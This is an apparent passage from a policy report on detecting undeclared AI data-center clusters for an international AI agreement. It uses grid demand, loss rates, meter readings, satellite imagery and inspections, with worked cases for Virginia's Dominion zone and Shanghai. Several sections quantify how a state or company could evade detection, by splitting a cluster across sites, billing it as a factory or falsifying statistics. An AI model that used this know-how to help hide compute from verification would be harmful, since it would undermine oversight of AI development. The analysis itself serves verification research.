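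Epoch AI estimates that connecting distant data centers for a training run would require a $410 million network, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build, and would delay a 100-day run by at most five days. It still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power for one, because a dispersed cluster has more parts that can fail and needs permits in many places.

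The average site would draw about 436 MW. If each site were in a separate 10 GW area, the average one would be just above the three-month detection limit of 400 MW for an area already under suspicion, but below the limit of about 550 MW for a search of all 65 American balancing areas. Only the three largest sites would exceed the higher limit.

Dividing 10 GW among 23 sites greatly lowers the load per region, but a project this large is still conspicuous because many of the sites share a region. Judging by their coordinates, 16 of them are in PJM's territory. Those 16 total 7.1 GW, well above the limit of about 4 GW for an area averaging 100 GW. Five of them are in northern Illinois and together draw 1,917 MW. If that part of the grid averages 10 GW and is as noisy as the example region, their load is three and a half times the search limit. An analyst with separate demand figures for northern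 Illinois should find them if they all opened at about the same time.

Smaller clusters gain far more from being split across sites. The figures in the next table are calculated, assuming that each site is in a different 10 GW area, with three months of data, 1% drift and a search of 65 areas.

| Total load | Number of sites | Load at each site | Chance of an alarm in a given site's area | Chance of an alarm in at least one |
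|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 23 | 436 MW | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 1 GW | 1 | 1,000 MW | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 GW | 2 | 500 MW | 80% | 96% |
| 1 GW | 5 | 200 MW | 3% | 16% |
| 1 GW | 10 | 100 MW | 0.3% | 3% |

Adding together the ten areas in the last row does not make the full 1 GW detectable, because the sum also includes the noise of all ten. The detection limit for the total is about 1,280 MW if the areas' errors are independent, and it approaches 4 GW if a common cause such as a recession makes the errors drift together.

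Splitting a cluster across sites helps hide its load from substation readings only when each site draws just a few megawatts. Epoch AI considers using more than 1,000 sites and sees little benefit, except perhaps for concealment. Such a cluster would also need different ways of handling communication between sites.

The power plants' own reports may also show a change. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most spare capacity on Epoch AI's list, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. If a data center drew on it continuously, the plant's output and fuel use would rise many times over, and EIA would collect both figures because the plant is connected to the grid.

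### Figures from the government under suspicion

The detection formula treats errors in a record as accidental. A government that wanted to hide a cluster could remove its consumption from the published figures or report it under another heading, and averaging more data would not remove the error. The most relevant evidence comes from China, where researchers have for decades checked official energy statistics against other records.

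The largest known corrections have been to coal figures. In 2015, China's statistics bureau raised its figures for coal use back to 2000, after a census of the economy had exposed gaps in reporting, especially by small companies. Chris Buckley of the New York Times reported that the new figures were up to 17% higher, with about 600 million tonnes added for 2012 alone. Power plants that burn 0.42 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour would generate about 1,400 TWh from that much coal, enough to supply a constant load of 160 GW for a year. An analyst who relied on the old figures would have been equally wrong whether or not the gaps were deliberate.

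Outside researchers had found signs of problems in China's energy statistics years before the 2015 revision. In 2006, Hajime Akimoto and colleagues compared the statistics with satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide and found that the pollution had grown much faster than national fuel figures implied. In 2012, Dabo Guan and colleagues calculated China's 2010 carbon dioxide emissions separately from national and provincial energy statistics. The provincial total was 1.4 billion tonnes higher, a difference about equal to Japan's annual emissions. The 2015 revision raised the national figures, consistent with both checks.

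Many economists nevertheless trust electricity data more than figures for economic output. Falsifying total electricity use would require falsifying several other figures in the energy balance, and officials have less reason to alter it. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), Jeremy Wallace found that the gap between Chinese provinces' reported economic growth and their growth in electricity use widened in years when provincial leaders changed. Wallace attributes this to the fact that economic growth makes headlines and affects careers, while few people watch the electricity figures.

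An earlier comparison is a warning against relying on energy data too heavily. In 2001, the economist Thomas Rawski noted that China had reported economic growth of 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while its energy use supposedly fell by 12.8%, and argued that the growth was exaggerated. The statistics bureau has since revised the energy figures, which now show an increase of about 8% over the same years. Growth may still have been exaggerated, but much of the mismatch came from the energy data. (These figures cover all energy, and coal from small mines is much harder to count than electricity.)

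People can also misreport electricity figures once others start watching them. In 2012, when investors were using the figures to judge how badly China's economy had slowed, Keith Bradsher of the New York Times reported that local officials were pressing power plant managers to understate the slowdown. His sources were power industry executives, so the scale is uncertain. Their account was supported by coal piling up at storage sites, which plants should have been burning if they were producing as much electricity as they reported.

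Trade records provide another check because the trading partner keeps its own records. Chinese customs figures for 2024 list more crude oil from Malaysia than Malaysia produces, and analysts attribute the excess to relabelled Iranian oil. A cluster that runs on domestic coal would leave no trade record of its fuel.

On balance, the evidence suggests that electricity data are harder to falsify than output data, but they are still not safe to rely on for this purpose. The errors that outsiders caught in Chinese coal and emissions figures were equivalent to well over 100 GW. Leaving a 1 GW cluster out of China's electricity total would lower the total by only 0.08%, and supplying the cluster would take about 3.7 million tonnes of coal a year, out of the more than 4 billion that China uses. Ordinary inconsistencies in the published figures are larger than that. An AI agreement that relied on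 electricity statistics would also give officials a reason to alter the statistics, which they mostly lack today.

False electricity statistics are far harder to keep consistent for a small area. In a province that uses 100 TWh a year, officials hiding a 1 GW load would have to remove almost 9% of consumption from its records and account for the generation that supplied it. If that power came from coal, the plants would need about 10,000 tonnes a day, or two trainloads, and satellites could detect those deliveries regardless of what the province reported.

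## Running the checks on a 100-megawatt and a 1-gigawatt cluster

Suppose an agreement requires its members to declare every large AI cluster, and two clusters go undeclared. One draws an average of 100 MW and the other an average of 1 GW. Both get all their power from the grid and run at full load from the first day.

We look for the clusters first in Virginia's Dominion zone, where hourly demand is public, and then in Shanghai, which ranks as a province. We chose Shanghai over Guizhou, a southwestern province better known for its data centers, because Shanghai's published consumption and loss rate for 2025 allow more of the checks. The detection limits for other provinces would be roughly proportional to their consumption.

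### The Dominion zone

The quickest way to find either cluster in Virginia is to ask the utilities, which may know about a site that its owner has not declared under the agreement. Blackwell (2026), who directs the data center practice at Dominion Energy, told PJM in a letter that the utility has collected detailed meter readings from its data center customers since 2013. It has about 52 such customers, few enough to check one by one. Their combined demand peaked at 4 GW in 2025, an average of about 77 MW each, so a 1 GW customer would stand out but a 100 MW customer would look ordinary.

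Both clusters would show up in contracts before they showed up in meter data. Dominion doesn't install a meter until the customer signs an electric service agreement. That agreement follows an engineering study, which takes 9 to 12 months, and an equipment order, which is typically placed three years before the site gets power.

An outsider sees only the totals. *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that on October 30, 2026 Dominion had 54.9 GW of data center capacity in some stage of contracting, with more than 12 GW of it under service agreements. Capacity under service agreements was 9.8 GW in July 2025, so it has grown by roughly 150 MW a month. The 100-megawatt cluster equals three weeks of that growth, and the 1-gigawatt cluster about seven months. Capacity in contracting also far exceeds expected use. It was 47 GW in July 2025, when the company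 forecast 16.6 GW of data center demand by 2046.

In the hourly data, the growth of declared sites is the main obstacle to detection. The detection limit is about 1,200 MW if the analyst misjudges a year's growth in demand by a quarter, but it could easily be higher. Data centers in the zone used 5,563 MW at the July 2025 peak, 593 MW more than PJM had forecast. If errors of that size are typical, the limit is 3.61 × 593, or about 2,100 MW, and the test would find the 1 GW cluster only about a quarter of the time.

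Subtracting the metered load of declared sites lowers the limit to about 480 MW after three months. PJM (2026) does something similar for its own forecasts, removing monthly data center load from EIA's commercial sales figures. An analyst who copies this step has to avoid two mistakes:

- Subtracting the utilities' total for all data centers would also remove the hidden cluster, if a utility knows it is a data center. The analyst should subtract only the sites declared under the agreement.
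- Dominion Energy's readings alone are not enough. Its customers' 4 GW peak is about 1.5 GW below PJM's figure for the zone, and much of the difference is probably load that electric cooperatives supply.

With the right subtraction, the 1 GW cluster would raise an alarm within about a week if it started at full power. A real cluster would take longer because its load would grow gradually. For its forecasts, PJM (2025) assumes that a data center needs at least 36 months to go from first power to full demand. If the cluster grew steadily over that time, its three-month average would pass the 480 MW limit after about 19 months. If it grew over one year, which a fast developer might manage, the average would pass the limit after about seven months. The 100 MW cluster would stay below the limit however quickly it grew.

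The same test can be run on Virginia's annual electricity sales, but it is slower. If declared data centers account for 40 of the state's 138 TWh, subtracting them lowers the detection limit from 970 to about 690 MW. But EIA's preliminary figures for 2025 came out in early 2026 and the final ones in October, so a cluster that opened in January 2025 could have run for more than a year before anyone could detect it this way.

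Reported losses would change only if a utility supplied the cluster without recording the sale. In that case the detection limit would be about 65 MW, assuming the zone's loss rate normally changes by 0.1 percentage points a year. Dominion's contract rules make an unmetered 100 MW customer unlikely.

### Shanghai

Shanghai's grid company reads every customer's meter at 15-minute intervals, so it already has the readings that would reveal either cluster. To get them, an outsider needs either an intelligence operation or China's agreement, and with the latter also needs a way to check that the readings are genuine.

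Hourly demand for the whole city would be much less revealing, even if China provided it. Shanghai's demand averages about 23.8 GW, which gives a three-month detection limit of about 960 MW with 1% drift. The 1 GW cluster is just above that limit, and the test would detect it 92% of the time. Using only the hours from 2 to 5 a.m. might lower the limit to about 720 MW, which would leave more margin for error in the baseline. Neither version would detect the 100 MW cluster.

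With published consumption figures alone, the analyst would have a 56% chance of detecting the 1 GW cluster. It would add 4.2% to the city's annual total, less than the 5.3% by which consumption grew in 2025. The detection limit is 1.5 GW, but a weather model that reduced the unexplained variation to 1% would lower it to about 860 MW. Only a full calendar year contains the cluster's whole effect, so if the cluster opened in July, the analyst would have to wait 18 months for the first full year to end, and then for the figures to be published.

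Of the published figures, the loss rate is the most sensitive to a load missing from sales. An unrecorded 100 MW cluster would raise Shanghai's loss rate from 2.55% to about 2.96%, and a 1 GW cluster would raise it to about 6.5%. The smaller cluster is just above the detection limit of 97 MW, but that limit is based on a single year's change in the loss rate. If the grid company bills the cluster as a factory, neither size would noticeably affect the loss rate.

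### The result for each record

The table assumes that the analyst already suspects the area. "Alarm" means the test would detect the cluster at least 90% of the time.

| Place | Record | 100 MW | 1 GW | Earliest alarm | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion zone | Substation and customer meters | Alarm | Alarm | Days | Cooperation of the utilities, or a legal order |
| Dominion zone | Hourly demand | No | Alarm, but only after subtracting declared sites | One week at full power; 7 to 19 months with a ramp | Public data, plus readings from declared sites |
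| Virginia | Annual sales | No | Alarm, but only after subtracting declared sites | More than a year | Public data, plus readings from declared sites |
| Dominion zone | Reported losses | Only if unrecorded | Only if unrecorded | Up to about two years | Published totals |
| Shanghai | Substation and customer meters | Alarm | Alarm | Days | China's agreement, or intelligence collection |
| Shanghai | Hourly demand | No | Alarm, barely | Three months | China's agreement, or intelligence collection |
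| Shanghai | Annual consumption | No | About an even chance | More than a year | Published totals |
| Shanghai | Reported losses | Only if unrecorded, and barely | Only if unrecorded | More than a year | Published totals |

In both places, an analyst needs readings from individual meters to find a metered 100 MW cluster. Regional data can be enough to find the 1 GW cluster, but in Virginia the useful regional data still depends on readings that the public doesn't get.

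### What else could have raised the alarm

Even if the extra load behind an alarm is real, it could come from a smelter, a chip factory, a chemical plant, a cryptocurrency mine or a declared data center that the analyst forgot to subtract.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match for the smaller cluster. EIA identified 137 US mining sites and found the maximum power of 101 of them, which averages 102 MW. The two largest share the site of a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and may need up to 500 MW each. No single mine on the list is as large as the 1 GW cluster, but those two together would be indistinguishable from it in a regional total.

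The list also dates from early 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still includes better tracking of mines among the government's options. Operators often stack the machines in shipping containers and move them to wherever power is cheap, so a new flat load missing from EIA's list may well be a mine.

Smelters are easier to rule out because one as large as the 572 MW smelter at Tiwai Point is hard to overlook. For chip factories and chemical plants, the analyst needs a list of the large ones in the area, with opening dates, to see whether any started up when the load appeared. A worldwide count would be of little help.

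Declared data centers are the hardest loads to rule out in a place like northern Virginia. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the worldwide estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW probably misses company-owned and Chinese ones. An undeclared cluster might also occupy one hall of a declared campus, in which case the utility would see a known customer using more power, which is usual in Virginia.

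### What the shape of the load can tell apart

Hourly readings from the suspected site will distinguish a cluster from a shopping centre or an office park, whose use falls at night. They can also help distinguish it from a cryptocurrency mine, because miners respond to prices. EIA reports that miners have cut their use when wholesale prices rose and have joined programs that pay large customers to switch off at peak times. One such program in Texas enlisted up to 1,530 MW of industrial load.

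An AI cluster has much less reason to shut down when electricity prices rise. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about $680 per megawatt-hour, so the owner would lose money by shutting down unless electricity cost more than that. If a 100 MW load disappears whenever the price reaches $200 per megawatt-hour, it is probably a mine. If the load keeps running, that is weaker evidence of an AI cluster, since a miner may have a fixed-price contract. This check also requires a market with hourly prices.

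Telling training from other computing takes a much faster meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method on five-minute windows of simulated data and found that it needs at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, it detected only 33% of training runs, and it did about as badly when the meter averaged over a full second. The 15-minute readings that utilities keep are therefore far too infrequent for this.

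A 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute window would also produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues dealt with this by accumulating evidence across windows, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. But they compared training with inference, not with smelters or mines, and they point out that other regular cycles can trigger the detector, such as those from a badly tuned controller, a batch of model evaluations, or servers that only process incoming prompts. They also mention two methods that need access to the chips. A probe on a chip's power cables, sampling ten million times a second, was 97% accurate at separating training from inference and non-AI work, and readings from the chip's own sensors once a second were 98.2% accurate at identifying training.

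Studies of illegal mining work at a much smaller scale:

| Study | What it looks for | Data it needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Ural State University | Miners of up to 200 kW on household contracts | Smart meter readings and a forecast of each customer's use | 98% |
| Harmonics study (2021) | Mining farms on local distribution lines | Measurements of electrical noise on the lines | Not a single percentage |

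The first comes from www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025), a news report that gives no separate rate for false alarms. Without that rate, 98% means little, because a method that classified every household as not mining would be at least 98% accurate if fewer than one in fifty were mining. The second comes from *The Detection of Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Electrical Distribution Systems* (2021), which uses mining machines' recognisable pattern of harmonics, the distortions that a machine's power supply adds to the smooth wave of the grid's current.

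Neither method transfers well to a 100 MW site. The Russian method works because a household running 200 kW of computers uses electricity very differently from its neighbours, but a cluster can't be compared with a normal household pattern. Harmonics might distinguish computers from a smelter, but someone would have to install the instruments near the site, so the analyst would already need to suspect it.

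### How many alarms are real

Suppose an analyst tests 300 areas at a 1% false alarm rate, and one of them contains a cluster at the detection limit. The test finds that cluster 90% of the time, so it produces an average of 0.9 real alarms. The other 299 areas produce an average of 2.99 false alarms.

**Share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.99) = 23%**

This calculation assumes that a cluster exists. If the analyst thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of that, the average number of real alarms falls to 0.09, and the share to 3%.

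It also counts only the false alarms that come from noise. If five of the other areas have each gained a new mine or factory as large as the cluster, the test will detect those too, adding about 4.5 alarms. Then only 11% of alarms would come from the cluster. A better statistical test can't fix this, because the extra loads are real.

The analyst could raise the alarm threshold until the whole search has a 1% false alarm rate. For 300 areas, this raises every detection limit by 46%, and a cluster at the old limit would trigger an alarm only 35% of the time. It is usually better to keep the lower threshold and check the few alarms it produces against a different kind of evidence.

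### Adding satellite images

After an alarm, the analyst can search images of the area for a building that might be an undeclared data center. Suppose this search finds a real cluster 90% of the time and wrongly picks out another building in 10% of areas without a cluster. Keeping only the alarms that the search confirms would cut the real ones from 0.9 to 0.81 and the false ones from 2.99 to about 0.3, which raises the share that are real from 23% to 73%. If the search finds no suspect building, the chance that the alarm was real drops to about 3%.

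The result depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If the search wrongly picked out a building in only 1% of areas, 96% of the confirmed alarms would be real. At 50%, 35% would be real, a small improvement for the work involved.

Published evidence on satellite detection is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They don't report how many sites were above 10 MW or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis. The true detection rate above 10 MW could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence) if the classifier found 10 sites out of 10, or as low as 90% if it found 30 out of 30.

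Both hypothetical clusters are far above 10 MW, so the classifier's failures don't directly apply to them, but they do apply to the cluster of 100,000 H100s that a state has split among twenty sites of 5 to 8.5 MW. If the classifier can't detect sites that small, a negative result isn't evidence against a data center in the area, and the chance that the alarm was real stays near 23%.

People can also examine the images themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, in images with a resolution of 50 cm or better. A data hall is usually the largest building around, with a flat, pale roof, rows of backup generators and either cooling towers or chillers. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

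These marks are less dependable than they sound:

- Cooling towers are suspicious on a small building, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. Among larger buildings 43% do. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square metres, so a 100 MW site may well be in the larger class, where the analyst has to count the towers instead of just noticing them.
- Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside, according to Epoch AI, and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.
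- In China, substations are often inside a plain rectangular building, though the cables coming out of it remain visible.

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering all of Shanghai, about 6,300 square kilometres, would cost roughly $95,000 at the lowest price, and the sharpest images would cost far more. Virginia is more than fifteen times as large. An analyst can save money by starting with free, low-resolution images, which show land clearing and new roofs. The electricity record gives an approximate start date, so the analyst can give low priority to any building that went up long before or after it.

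Koopmanschap and Barten call power and imagery independent channels. This holds for noise, since a mild winter that causes an error in the baseline model won't put chillers on a roof. But the channels are not independent for mines and legitimate data centers, which can trigger the electricity test and also look like data centers from above. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale under a headline that calls it a data centre. The image shows that the site is running, but not what it computes. In the example with five new mines or factories, if all five looked like data centers, only about 16% of confirmed alarms would come from the hidden cluster.

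Backup generators may help distinguish a data center from a cryptocurrency mine. A miner who switches off whenever power is expensive has little use for them, so long rows of generators suggest a data center. Their absence is weaker evidence of a mine, because Epoch AI finds that many of the largest AI sites have less backup capacity than their peak load.

The remaining cases need inspections, which are scarce. Daley (2026, *Proving the Negative*) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. An analyst who searched 300 areas four times a year would have about 12 false alarms a year to resolve, more than the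 seven inspections the United States wanted. If the analyst first checked them against images, with the 10% error rate, about one would remain.

### What it means if there is no alarm

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring when the test was more likely to find the cluster. The table starts from a 10% chance that an area contains an undeclared cluster of the given size and shows the chance that remains after the test finds nothing. It covers only clusters that draw their power from the grid at a single site.

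| Test that found nothing | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion zone, hourly demand after subtracting declared sites | 9.6% | Below 0.1% |
| Dominion zone, hourly demand with a 1,200 MW limit | 9.9% | 2.7% |
| Shanghai, hourly demand | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Shanghai, annual consumption | 9.9% | 4.7% |

None of these tests gives much reassurance that a 100 MW cluster is absent, and a government that cited its regional demand figures as proof would be offering almost no evidence. Hourly data can come close to ruling out a 1 GW cluster, but Shanghai's annual total only halves the suspicion that one exists.

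If the loss figures trigger no alarm, an unrecorded load of either size is less likely, but a load that the utility bills under another name is just as likely as before. Readings from every large connection would rule out both. A 100 MW load is obvious on its own meter, so the main remaining doubt is whether the list of meters is complete. An inspector can test that by picking substations from satellite images and asking the utility for the readings from each one.
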